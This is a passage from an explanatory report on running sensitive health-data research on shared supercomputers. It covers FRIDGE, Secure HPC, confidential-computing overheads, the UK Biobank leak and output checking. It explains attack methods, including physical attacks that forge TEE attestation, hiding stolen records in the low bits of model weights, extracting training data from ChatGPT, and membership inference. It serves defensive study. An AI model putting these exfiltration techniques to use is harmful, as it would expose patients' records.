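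Every project has its own virtual network and InfiniBand partition, and can reach only the systems it needs, such as a dedicated Lustre file system. Researchers connect through Statistics Netherlands' remote desktop, which blocks copy and paste. The agency's staff check all results before releasing them. The platform passed a security company's penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, before its first three research projects began.

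Scheerman and colleagues measured how much the virtual machines slowed computation. The table gives performance on the secure platform divided by performance on ordinary Cartesius nodes, so 1 means no loss.

| Test | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computation (HPCG) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Combining results from all processes (AllReduce) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
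| Reading files | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Writing files | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Most work lost less than 10 per cent of its speed, but writing to the file system lost nearly half on eight nodes, and the team had not yet found out why. At the remaining speed of about 11.6 gigabytes a second, saving the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about 12 seconds, compared with just under seven on ordinary nodes. That is tolerable for a job that saves its weights once an hour. However, the tests stopped at eight nodes and the writing penalty grew as nodes were added, so the results are a poor guide to a training run on hundreds of nodes.

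For the researchers, the extra computing power far outweighed these losses. A team at Delft needed four months to calculate a set of neighbourhood statistics on Statistics Netherlands' own secure system, but only a week on 24 of SURF's nodes.

The main objection to the design is that a virtual machine does not protect its contents from the host. The host's operating system manages the virtual machine's memory and can read it, so virtual machines help only if nobody else can reach the host. SURF only partly meets this condition. Each large virtual machine has a node to itself, but small ones from several projects can share a node. The hosts are also ordinary Cartesius nodes, since SURF left the cluster as it was. An intruder who had kept root access to one of them could read the population records as soon as a protected job arrived. An operator could reduce this risk by rebooting the hosts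 before a protected job arrives, as Oak Ridge does.

SURF's own administrators can also reach the hosts. The safeguards against them are legal. Contracts set out the liabilities of SURF and Statistics Netherlands, and SURF's data managers and their supervisors sign confidentiality statements.

Researchers in one project wanted to link DNA profiles from a register of twins to government records, and needed an operator that both they and Statistics Netherlands could trust with their data. SURF made the link as the trusted third party, so Statistics Netherlands never had access to the DNA and the researchers never learned whose government records they were using. If the design had locked SURF out completely, someone else would have had to make the link.

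### FRIDGE: extending an existing enclave

At Oak Ridge, the supercomputer's operator also governs the protected environment. This can be a problem for a British TRE that holds hospital records, because its agreements with the records' owners may not let it pass the data to a supercomputing centre. FRIDGE (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension) lets such a TRE borrow part of a supercomputer and run that part under the TRE's own rules. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, leads the project with University College London and the universities of Cambridge and Bristol.

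FRIDGE runs on Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, the first two machines of the government's AI Research Resource. Both are widely shared. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 British universities accounted for 414 projects on the resource. In November 2026, Isambard-AI was the fifteenth most powerful supercomputer in the world and Dawn was 117th.

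The team chose a "satellite" for each supercomputer rather than a complete TRE. A satellite depends on an existing home TRE for most of its functions. According to slides from DARE UK (2026), the programme that funded the work, a satellite takes up less of the machine and needs less new governance.

The legal advantage is probably larger. According to the Turing Institute's overview of FRIDGE, the borrowed part formally belongs to the home TRE, so the supercomputer's owner does not have to join any data-sharing agreement and the TRE does not have to rewrite its agreements with the data owners. This argument depends on good isolation, since a hospital would have little reason to accept it if the supercomputer's staff could routinely see its records.

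Martin O'Reilly, the institute's director of research engineering, described the set-up in a February 2026 talk:

1. The supercomputer's owner isolates a group of computers, so that they can no longer communicate with the internet or the rest of the machine, and hands control of them to the TRE's operator.
2. The TRE's operator configures those computers as part of its TRE.
3. The operator opens a secure tunnel between the two parts of the TRE, which can then communicate only with each other.

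The isolated group is a tenancy. In *K8TRE and FRIDGE*, Harding, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that FRIDGE defines how to secure the tenancy but not what runs inside it. Other TRE software can therefore use it, including K8TRE, an open-source system that several institutions are deploying.

### How a job runs inside the tenancy

FRIDGE divides the tenancy into two clusters that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. The Alan Turing Institute calls them the access cluster and the isolated cluster. The access cluster handles the connection to the home TRE, and the isolated cluster holds the sensitive data and runs the jobs. A firewall between them allows only administrators' commands, researchers' job requests and software downloads.

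Researchers stay in their home TRE throughout. Those with permission to submit jobs send them to what looks like a local service, and the access cluster passes them on. Each job runs without administrator privileges. It can read the input data but not change them, and it writes its results to a separate store for the researcher to retrieve.

Software enters the isolated cluster as containers. The access cluster hosts a repository of containers copied from approved public collections, such as Docker Hub, or built by the researchers. The isolated cluster can fetch containers from this repository but cannot contact the public collections directly.

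This arrangement offers some protection against malicious software. If such software broke out of its container and took over a node in the isolated cluster, it would still have no permitted route to the internet. To get data out, it would also have to defeat the firewall or misuse one of the few connections the firewall allows.

### Who answers for what

Several organisations must cooperate to keep a FRIDGE tenancy safe. The Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the main duties, and the institute's role descriptions give the details.

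| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer's owner | Hardware, physical network, isolation of the tenancy, management of the Kubernetes clusters |
| TRE's operator | TRE software, user accounts, approval of researchers, encryption, the data and the outputs |
| Resource allocator, probably a national body | Deciding whether a project should have computing time, and how much |
| Data owner | Approving the use of the data and setting the conditions |
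| Lead researcher | Nominating researchers, uploading the data and answering for their safe use |

A joint group from the organisations involved manages everyday risks and refers serious ones to a senior governance body.

The supercomputer's owner has as little responsibility as possible, but its role is still critical. If its administrators configure the isolation badly, the TRE's operator may not find out. The administrators also take down the clusters at the end of a project. They confirm to the TRE's operator that the data has been deleted, the operator tells the lead researcher, and the researcher tells the data owner, such as a hospital, which cannot inspect the disks itself.

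FRIDGE encrypts sensitive data in storage, in some cases with keys that Kubernetes provides. The supercomputer's owner manages the Kubernetes clusters, so the owner's administrators might be able to obtain those keys unless the TRE's operator keeps them elsewhere.

The institute's documents and its director differ on how much the isolation achieves. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Architecture and Governance*, the tenancy "must" hide its data, programs and network traffic from the host system. O'Reilly acknowledged in his talk that the hosting agreement legally bars the supercomputer's owner from looking inside, but that the owner could still do so by breaking the agreement. He said this might not be good enough for highly sensitive data. A successor project, TRUSTEE, is testing confidential computing as a remedy, with £319,731 from DARE UK.

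The institute also aims for a design in which no single failure would let data out. This is plausible when a researcher is careless or a container is faulty, because several other controls would still apply. It is much less plausible when an administrator at the supercomputing centre is dishonest, because that person may be able to bypass several controls at once.

FRIDGE is still an improvement for a data owner who already trusts a TRE. The people who run the TRE still decide who may use the records, what software runs on them and what leaves. The owner has to trust the supercomputing centre only to build the isolation properly, stay out of the tenancy and delete the data at the end. By contrast, Oak Ridge's staff both run the machine and govern access to the protected environment.

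### FRIDGE in late 2026

The first phase of FRIDGE ran from February 2025 to March 2026. By the end of July, the team had implemented it on both supercomputers and, according to DARE UK, had shown that the shared-responsibility model worked. FRIDGE was one of six projects that tested new methods for British TREs. According to DARE UK's summary of their final reports, governance, policy and coordination were still holding back wider use, and better technology alone would not fix this.

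A follow-on project, AIRR-BRIDGE, is now trying the design on real research. According to DARE UK's *Research Exemplars*, it has 12 months and £487,300 to connect TREs at the Turing Institute and King's College London to Dawn and Isambard-AI. The researchers will study heart scans, breast cancer pathology and brain scans. They need a supercomputer because their datasets are so large. UK Biobank follows 500,000 volunteers, and one London collection has 170,000 brain images from 40,000 patients. In July the project was still "progressing towards production", so FRIDGE had shown that the method could work but was not yet an established service.

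Expanding from a few projects to a national service will raise problems that the team could avoid with the prototype. In February, O'Reilly said the team wanted to keep a single shared copy of each dataset while enforcing its supplier's access rules, and to find a way to give access to researchers who have no home TRE. The team also had to work out how to support hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers. FRIDGE does not cover the many small AI workstations run by individual laboratories.

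Capacity may also become a constraint, because other users cannot use a tenancy's nodes while it exists. Salmon reports that the AI Research Resource had enough capacity for its users in its first phase, but that a government-commissioned evaluation had already found signs that capacity was limiting demand. A TRE that needs hundreds of GPUs for several weeks will have to compete for them with university researchers and, increasingly, with start-ups that the government's investment fund supports.

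## Protecting data from the system's own administrators

The supercomputing centre that hosts a FRIDGE tenancy is not allowed to look inside it, but O'Reilly acknowledged in February 2026 that it technically can. The data owner therefore trusts the centre by contract, meaning that an agreement forbids the administrators from reading data they are able to read. Trust by construction means that the system gives them no practical way to read it. Construction matters even when the staff are honest, because a contract does not stop an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password.

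It can be hard to tell which kind of trust a centre is offering. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes medical research environments at CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, where the research institution rents basic infrastructure and runs its own software on it. According to the paper, CSCS handles only encrypted resources and cannot see the work. This arrangement divides the duties clearly, but, as with SURF's virtual clusters, the host can normally read data in memory even if the disks and network links are encrypted. A hospital would want to know what stops the centre from reading its data while a job is running.

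### Göttingen's Secure HPC

GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, has gone unusually far in building protection into the design of a shared cluster. In *Secure HPC*, Nolte, Spicher and colleagues (2023) assume that an attacker already has root on every machine that users can reach, including the login nodes and ordinary compute nodes. Such an attacker can read the shared storage, submit jobs as any user and tamper with the shared software. They also argue that nobody should trust an administrator completely. Their solution is to allow only encrypted material on the machines that users can reach.

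Suppose the doctoral student wants to analyse recordings of patients' sleep. Her job goes through eight steps:

1. On her own computer, she puts the recordings in one encrypted container file and her software in another. She writes a batch script, encrypts it with the secure nodes' public key, and signs it with a private key that never leaves her computer.
2. She uploads the encrypted files to the cluster's shared storage. She sends their keys separately to a key server, which runs a program called Vault.
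3. She submits the encrypted script to Slurm in the usual way.
4. Slurm assigns her a secure node. It looks only at her user ID, which an intruder with root could fake.
5. Before running any of her code, the node checks her signature. An intruder who has submitted a job in her name fails here.
6. The node decrypts the script with its private key.
7. The script contains a token, which the node exchanges for her decryption keys at the key server. Each token works only once and soon expires.
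8. The node decrypts the recordings and the software and runs the job. The software can write only to another encrypted container. When the job ends, the node deletes the keys, and she downloads the results and decrypts them at home.

If a thief uses the single-use token first, the student's own job fails, so she knows that something is wrong. The thief would probably not get a key anyway, because the key server sends keys only to the network addresses of secure nodes. If he faked one of these addresses, the server's reply would go to the real node. Staff can also disable Vault's root account so that its administrator cannot look up users' keys.

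The secure nodes boot from a special system image, as at Oak Ridge. The image turns off remote login and the usual monitoring, and its firewall blocks nearly all connections. GWDG can convert ordinary nodes into secure ones with a script that changes their settings and reboots them, so it does not need to buy separate hardware.

### Partition keys

Jobs send their intermediate results over the interconnect unencrypted, so GWDG uses partition keys to keep other nodes from receiving this traffic. A partition key is a number that marks a node as a member of a group. The switch drops any packet addressed to a node that lacks the right key. Both InfiniBand and Omni-Path, the interconnect in Göttingen, work this way.

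A central program called the fabric manager sends the switches and the nodes' network cards their keys. Software on a node cannot change the keys in its card, so having root on an ordinary node does not help an intruder join the secure group. An intruder might instead start a rival fabric manager. GWDG prevents this by giving the real one its own partition, which only network cards with approved hardware identifiers can join fully.

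Secure and ordinary nodes still need the same storage servers. The design has three groups: ordinary nodes, secure nodes and storage. The storage servers are full members of the storage partition and can communicate with every other member. The other nodes are limited members, so they can reach the storage servers but not one another. In 2023 this feature did not yet work on GWDG's system, and staff used a less flexible workaround that they considered equally safe.

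An intruder who took over a storage server could use it to reach the secure nodes. GWDG therefore has to guard the storage servers as closely as the fabric manager, even though the files on them are encrypted.

### How much speed it costs

Nolte and colleagues ran several tests of how much encryption slows storage, and the results varied widely. When they kept the encrypted container in a node's memory, where no disk or network could slow it down, writing reached about 80 per cent of its ideal speed. On the cluster's parallel file system, one node wrote at about 23 per cent of normal speed, or 0.6 gibibytes a second. At that rate, saving the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about three and a half minutes, compared with less than 50 seconds without encryption. The in-memory test used a much newer Linux kernel, which may explain part of the difference.

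Only one node at a time can write to this kind of container, so larger jobs need another method. Nolte and colleagues tried eCryptFS, which encrypts files individually. With ten nodes writing at once, it was 8 per cent slower than the plain file system. It could not handle several nodes writing to the same file, as some scientific programs do. AI training programs could avoid this problem by having each process save its part of the model to a separate file.

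The team also ran a real medical application, in which an AI program assigned sleep stages to 100 overnight recordings. The median time per recording was 220 seconds in the secure workflow and 213.5 seconds in the ordinary one, so the secure workflow ran at about 97 per cent of ordinary speed. Security steps such as checking the signature and fetching the keys added a fixed 6.6 seconds per job. The recordings average a few hundred megabytes at most, so storage speed hardly mattered. The result is encouraging for jobs that mostly compute, but it is a poor guide to a training run that constantly reads new images or saves large checkpoints.

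### What the user must still trust, and what she loses

Secure HPC still depends on several machines that an attacker must not control. The most important is the image server, which supplies the secure nodes' operating system image and holds the private key that decrypts the users' scripts. Anyone who controlled it could add a program that copies patient data out of memory. GWDG keeps this server in an inner security zone that even its ordinary administrative machines cannot log in to. The network that delivers the image to the nodes must also be secure.

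This design reduces the number of people the data owner has to trust. Someone with root on the login nodes or access to the storage servers' files gets only encrypted data, but the few people who can change the image or the fabric manager's settings could still defeat the design. The data owner has to rely on a contract for protection against those people.

The student's own computer must also be secure, because it holds the unencrypted recordings and her signing key. GWDG's *Secure HPC*, the documentation of the current service, requires a secure Linux machine and rules out most machines in public clouds. The method is unsuitable for a lot of controlled data, because the user starts with a full copy on her own computer and retrieves her results without anyone checking them. Riverside, for example, forbids researchers to download controlled genomes to a workstation. Because Secure HPC protects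 data from the cluster but not from the researcher, it would suit a hospital that wants to analyse its own records on somebody else's computer.

Users also give up some convenience. They can run only batch jobs, so the student cannot log in to the node to see why her program has crashed. She cannot use the cluster's shared software either, because an intruder might have altered it. She has to pack everything she needs into her encrypted container or ask the staff to add it to the system image.

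*HPC-nativer 5-SAFE Trusted Research Environment (TRE) für skalierbare Medizinische Datenanalyse* (Quentin, Nolte and Kunkel, 2025) describes a Göttingen design that restores interactive work and adds controls on the researcher. Users work on a remote desktop with no internet access and cannot export files without a manual review. Each file has its own key, which the system encrypts with the public key of each user who may read the file, so a stolen key database would be unusable. In September 2025 the software was ready, but GWDG had not yet deployed it on the cluster.

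The new design's creators acknowledge that the user's private key stays in the node's memory during the session, where an attacker with a previously unknown exploit could in theory extract it. They also see no way to stop a malicious researcher from recording the screen.

### Confidential computing

Both Göttingen designs leave the decrypted data exposed to root in the node's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this exposure with a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main TEEs on current server processors, protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has.

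For AI work, the GPU must also be inside the protected area. NVIDIA has offered this since the H100, and the newer B200 supports it too. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the design trusts only the processor and GPU packages, which include the GPU's own memory. Because an attacker could be listening on the connections between these packages, the chips encrypt everything they send to one another.

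Encryption is not enough by itself, because a dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine and tell the data owner that it is a protected one. Attestation is the defence against this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the mechanism, which a data owner could use as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
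2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the owner can trace back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
3. The data owner checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software she approved.
4. If everything matches, she sends the key that decrypts her data.

In Göttingen, the key server identifies a secure node by its network address, and the user trusts the image server to have given that node the right software. With attestation, a signed report from the chip replaces both the address check and the trust in the image server. A cluster could combine Göttingen's approach with a trusted execution environment (TEE), since a TEE does not cover uploading and storing the data. Nolte and colleagues listed TEEs as future work, partly because they might let several groups share a node safely.

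Even when attestation works perfectly, the fingerprint only identifies the software and does not show that it is free of bugs. An approved program that sends data to the wrong place will still do so inside a TEE. NVIDIA also does not claim to protect against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. The host can still switch the machine off at any time.

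### What confidential computing costs on one GPU

Calculations inside a protected GPU run at nearly full speed. Moving data and commands between chips causes the delays, so programs that do more of it slow down more.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on one H100 in Google's cloud. In confidential mode, the smaller model generated text 15 per cent more slowly and the larger 17 per cent more slowly. (The paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) Answers also took 22 to 28 per cent longer to begin.

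The loss is larger if the operator keeps replacing one model with another on the same GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an unprotected H100 then had 45 to 70 per cent higher throughput, so confidential mode lost 31 to 41 per cent. Loading a model into a protected GPU is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second on a protected B200, compared with 51.6 normally. At those rates, the 140-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds to load instead of less than three. A researcher who loads one model and uses it all day would barely notice the delay.

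Asad and Grunseid trace much of the remaining cost to software. Each command that the processor sends to a protected GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. In one of their tests, a language model needed about 185 commands for each step of its answer:

185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51. A program can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of commands once and sending it as a single command. In another widely used program, confidential mode added an overhead of 34 to 39 per cent before the researchers patched the software and about 1 per cent afterwards.

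Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so it would be useful for someone without a commercial interest to repeat their tests. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which tested the newer B300 and a smaller GPU, also finds the bottleneck in the path that carries the protected data, not in the GPU itself.

### What it costs on many GPUs

GPUs that train a model together have to combine their results after every step, and in confidential mode they must encrypt each exchange. Lee and colleagues calculated how quickly this adds up. For GPT-2-XL, a language model that made 142 exchanges per step, four GPUs needed:

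4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704 encryption and checking operations

Lee and colleagues found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending results in fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times. But NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own software.

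Asad and Grunseid later ran tests on eight B200 GPUs, which encrypt the traffic between them in hardware. Training took only 11 to 13 per cent longer, or 24 per cent longer with a faster but less precise number format. These results are much better evidence about current machines. The table converts all the measurements to the same unit.

| Work | Hardware | Share of normal speed lost | Measured by |
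|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, one GPU | H100 | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Answering requests while swapping models, one GPU | H100 | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Answering requests, one GPU, unpatched software | B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, one GPU, patched software | B200 | About 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, eight GPUs, patched software | B200 | About 3%, but 14% for short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
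| Training, eight GPUs | B200 | 10–12%, or 19% with the less precise format | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training GPT-2-XL, four GPUs, after tuning | Encryption imitated in software | 67% | Lee and colleagues |

All of these tests ran on a single machine, while large training runs use hundreds. Confidential mode blocks remote direct memory access between GPUs in different nodes, so the data must pass through the processors of both machines and the slow encrypted path that also delays loading. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect. A new standard, TDISP, should eventually let network cards join the protected area, but their system did not yet support it. Without published measurements across many nodes, a supercomputing centre cannot safely assume that the loss will stay near 10 per cent.

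Confidential mode also disables the GPU's profiling tools and precise timers, because they could leak information about the protected data. Researchers use these tools to find out why their code is slow, so they would probably have to tune it on unprotected nodes first.

### Physical attacks

In 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the trusted execution environments of server processors. In each case, they placed a small device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM worked against both Intel and AMD servers. According to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, the weakness is in the hardware's design, and someone with physical access, such as a data centre maintenance worker, could exploit it without leaving a trace.

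*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to newer machines with DDR5 memory. The paper reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000. The attack exploits a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same, so an observer can look for patterns without breaking the encryption.

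In this way the researchers recovered the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. With that key, they could sign false reports for machines that had no protection. NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's TEE, so they could also pass its attestation while running programs unprotected. A data owner who checked the false reports as described above would have accepted them and sent her key.

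The manufacturers do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel reiterated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to SecurityWeek, Intel responded to Battering RAM by advising customers to protect their machines physically and pointing to another memory-encryption feature on some of its processors. Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the encryption on current processors.

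The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's physical security but not every employee with a password. It is less reassuring for a hospital that wants protection from everyone at a supercomputing centre. The attackers needed physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and some of the centre's staff have both. A TEE still shuts out remote administrators and intruders who have stolen their passwords. That is a large improvement over FRIDGE's present arrangement, although it may not be enough for a very valuable AI model.

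Forged reports are another problem, because the attacker does not have to touch the centre's machines. He could extract a key from his own server and use it to make that server look like a genuine protected node. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors they know to be in a safe place. A supercomputing centre could easily supply a list of its processors, but the data owner would then have to trust the centre to keep the list accurate and the machine room locked.

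### TRUSTEE

TRUSTEE (Trusted Research on Untrusted Systems using Trusted Execution Environments) is the successor to FRIDGE. According to DARE UK's *Next-Gen Catalysts*, the Alan Turing Institute leads the 12-month project with University College London and UK Biobank. The team plans to demonstrate a secure analysis inside a TEE and to write guidance on governance and assurance. It will also ask members of the public what would make them trust such a system.

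For a supercomputer, the plan is to add confidential computing to a FRIDGE tenancy. The contract and network isolation would remain, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect the data if the host broke the contract. An attacker on the centre's staff would then also have to get past the TEE, which would probably require opening a machine in a room with cameras and access logs.

The team also wants to let TREs use the small AI computers that belong to individual laboratories. These computers would have no hosting agreement, and the TEE would have to hide the data from the lab that owns the machine. O'Reilly acknowledges in the slides that this arrangement has fewer layers of protection. It is also much more exposed to the attacks of 2025, because the lab has the computer in its own office and can open it at any time.

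## Checking what leaves, including trained models

Encrypted memory and isolated networks protect data from unauthorised people, but researchers need authorised access to do their analysis. If an enclave also lets them copy files out freely, it relies on their honesty and fear of getting caught to protect the data.

UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 British volunteers, discovered in April 2026 that people were advertising its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Since 2024 it had required nearly all new projects to work on its cloud platform, where it had marked its own data files so that nobody could download them. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether they were following the rule against disguising participants' records as results.

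UK Biobank's oversight committee concludes that people probably altered the data inside the platform and then exported them in this way (UK Biobank, 2026). UK Biobank linked three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researcher said that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account, but UK Biobank could not verify this independently. The records contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them.

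A minister told the House of Commons that this was not a cyber-attack but "a legitimate download", according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). The borrowed accounts make "legitimate" questionable, but the platform treated these downloads like any others. A limit on how much data can leave, which some AI companies use to protect model weights, might not have helped, because a table of 500,000 people at 100 bytes each takes up only 50 megabytes.

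### The Five Safes

Most British TREs organise their controls under five headings, known as the Five Safes. The Office for National Statistics began the framework in 2003, originally with four. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, explain the current version:

- Safe people: only trained and accredited researchers get access.
- Safe projects: the research is appropriate and ethical, and it benefits the public.
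- Safe settings: researchers work in a secure, controlled environment.
- Safe data: the operator removes direct identifiers and supplies no more data than the project needs.
- Safe outputs: someone checks the results before they leave.

Nodemaps, reboots and encrypted memory all belong under safe settings. The framework doesn't specify how strict each control must be, so an organisation can adopt all five and still leave a large gap. UK Biobank had adopted them, but its main check on outputs was to review researchers' publications. Such a review might catch an identifying table in a paper, but only after the file has left the platform. It is also unlikely to catch a person who wants to sell records, since they have no reason to publish them.

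Jefferson and Smith write that most secure environments for health data check files before release, but that UK Biobank relied more on contracts. They recommend independent accreditation because Britain has about 100 such environments and no mandatory standard for them. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the government expects of organisations that hold human genomes. The security measures follow the Five Safes, according to *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) from England's Health Research Authority.

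### The path of an export

Suppose the doctoral student has finished an analysis in a British TRE and needs three tables for her thesis. A typical export has four stages:

1. **Request.** She puts the tables in an export folder and explains what each number means and how many patients it covers. The TRE blocks other ways out. For instance, SATRE's *Health Informatics Centre Trusted Research Environment (HIC-TRE), University of Dundee*, an assessment of one Scottish TRE, includes a mandatory rule that users must not be able to copy data out through the clipboard.
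2. **Review.** A trained member of staff from outside her project opens every file. The reviewer looks for individual records, small counts and numbers that could reveal something in combination with earlier releases.
3. **Release.** The system copies the approved files to a place where she can download them. It has to release exactly the version that the reviewer saw, or she could swap the files after approval.
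4. **Log.** The TRE records who asked, who approved and when, and keeps a copy of what left.

Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* calls this kind of system an "airlock". The student could still photograph her screen, but at 50 records per screen, she would need 10,000 photographs to copy 500,000 records, so the airlock makes large-scale theft slow and conspicuous.

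The main disadvantage is the labour. A UK Biobank tender notice (2026) describes output checking in TREs as manual work by data analysts or administrators. UK Biobank's oversight committee reports that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. When UK Biobank closed its platform in April, it emailed 28,582 researchers, which would be roughly 360 per reviewer.

Blocking all exports also disrupts research. Researchers told UK Biobank that the suspension threatened their thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded projects. According to its *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank planned to reopen in phases from September 2026, at first without downloads. It would add a manual check with limited capacity later that year, and aimed to have an automated check by early 2027.

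The automated check will use AI to decide which files are safe. This should be faster and more consistent than 80 people, but a dishonest researcher might keep altering a file until it passes. UK Biobank would be wise to have a person look at repeated rejections.

### Relying on contracts and logs

Some American enclaves have no independent reviewer. Purdue's Weber relies on logs and training instead, and San Diego's compliant cluster relies on users to obey its ban on downloads. The Census Bureau's research data centres and Medicare's own enclave, however, check results before release.

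The rules partly explain this. NIST SP 800-171 requires operators to control where CUI goes and to keep logs, but it doesn't require anyone to check tables for small counts. NIH's draft policy on controlled data (2025) would require repositories outside its own system, at a minimum, to review access requests, verify who is making them, restrict sharing with countries of concern and meet a security standard. None of these requirements is a check on what approved users later take out.

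This approach makes some sense for defence work. An engineer may have to send her finished drawing to the contractor, and the drawing is as controlled as the data she started with. Its release depends on whether the recipient is allowed to have it, and a reviewer trained to find small counts in tables can't help much with that. Output checking is better suited to research on people, where very sensitive records can produce a harmless average.

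For patient data, contracts and logs are a weak substitute for checking what leaves. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, and it learned of them from an anonymous tip. It then had to obtain archived logs going back to mid-2024, which it warned might be incomplete. A log also records only which account downloaded a file, which may not identify the person if a colleague has borrowed the password.

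UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved, and the threat of a ban probably deters researchers whose careers depend on the data. It is less likely to deter temporary employees, and one hospital said its seller was one. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that approving people before they get access is not enough, and that audit logs need an institution that is accountable for what happens to the data afterwards.

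### Two patients and a subtraction

Reviewers use statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for preventing published statistics from revealing facts about individuals. For example, suppose the student has studied 450 adults who had a particular operation at one hospital, and wants to export this table:

| Age | Patients | Patients with HIV |
|---|---|---|
| 18–64 | 310 | 14 |
| 65–84 | 138 | 12 |
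| 85 and over | 2 | 2 |

Both of the oldest patients in the table have HIV, so a neighbour who knows that an 87-year-old man had this operation at the hospital can learn his diagnosis, even though the table contains no names. A reviewer would reject the table under any rule against small counts, such as Medicare's ban on cells of one to ten patients.

Blanking out the bottom row would not help if the table also gave a total of 28 patients with HIV, because 28 − 14 − 12 = 2. The student could instead merge the two older groups. The new row would show 140 patients aged 65 and over, 14 of them with HIV, and nobody could work out the 87-year-old's diagnosis.

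A reviewer can also approve two harmless tables that are dangerous together. Suppose the student exports the figures for all adults. A month later, another project using the same records exports figures for adults up to the age of 84:

| Group | Patients | Patients with HIV |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 450 | 28 |
| Ages 18–84 | 448 | 26 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 |

Every number in the first two rows is well above ten, but anyone who has both rows can subtract one from the other and recover the cell the reviewer rejected. This is called differencing. To catch it, a reviewer has to compare each new table with everything already released, including other projects' results. A thousand released tables make 499,500 possible pairs, so nobody can do this reliably by eye.

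Rounding every count to the nearest five is an easy defence, but it makes every published figure slightly wrong. The first row becomes 450 and 30, and the second becomes 450 and 25. Subtracting the second row from the first then gives zero patients aged 85 and over but five with HIV in that age group, which is impossible.

### Why nobody can read a weights file

These methods depend on the reviewer knowing what each number means, but no single weight in a trained model stands for a patient or a diagnosis. Inspecting the earlier 70-billion-parameter model at one weight per second would take more than 2,200 years and still not show whether the model could reveal anyone's records.

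A few simple kinds of model are easier to judge because they contain training records outright. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so exporting the model also exports the patient records it was trained on.

A dishonest researcher could also hide data in a weights file. She could overwrite the last bit of each weight with a bit of the stolen data. This would probably have little effect on the model's answers, and it would not change the file's size, so a reviewer who checked the size would not detect it. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold 8.75 gigabytes this way, or 17.5 kilobytes for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants.

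Researchers can also leak data unintentionally, because a model may memorise some of its training data and reproduce it when given the right prompt. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) names this as a risk and lists several studies of it. In one of these, from 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word.

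That model was trained on text, much of it from the internet, and a model trained on genomes or blood tests may memorise more or less than it did. UK Biobank's committee still sees "a reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on its participants' records to reproduce those records, and wants an expedited review of the risk.

### Membership inference

A model can also give away who was in its training data without reproducing any records. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Models tend to be more confident about records they have seen before, and the attacker can exploit this:

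1. He trains several similar models of his own, some with the person's record and some without it.
2. He notes how confident each of them is about that record.
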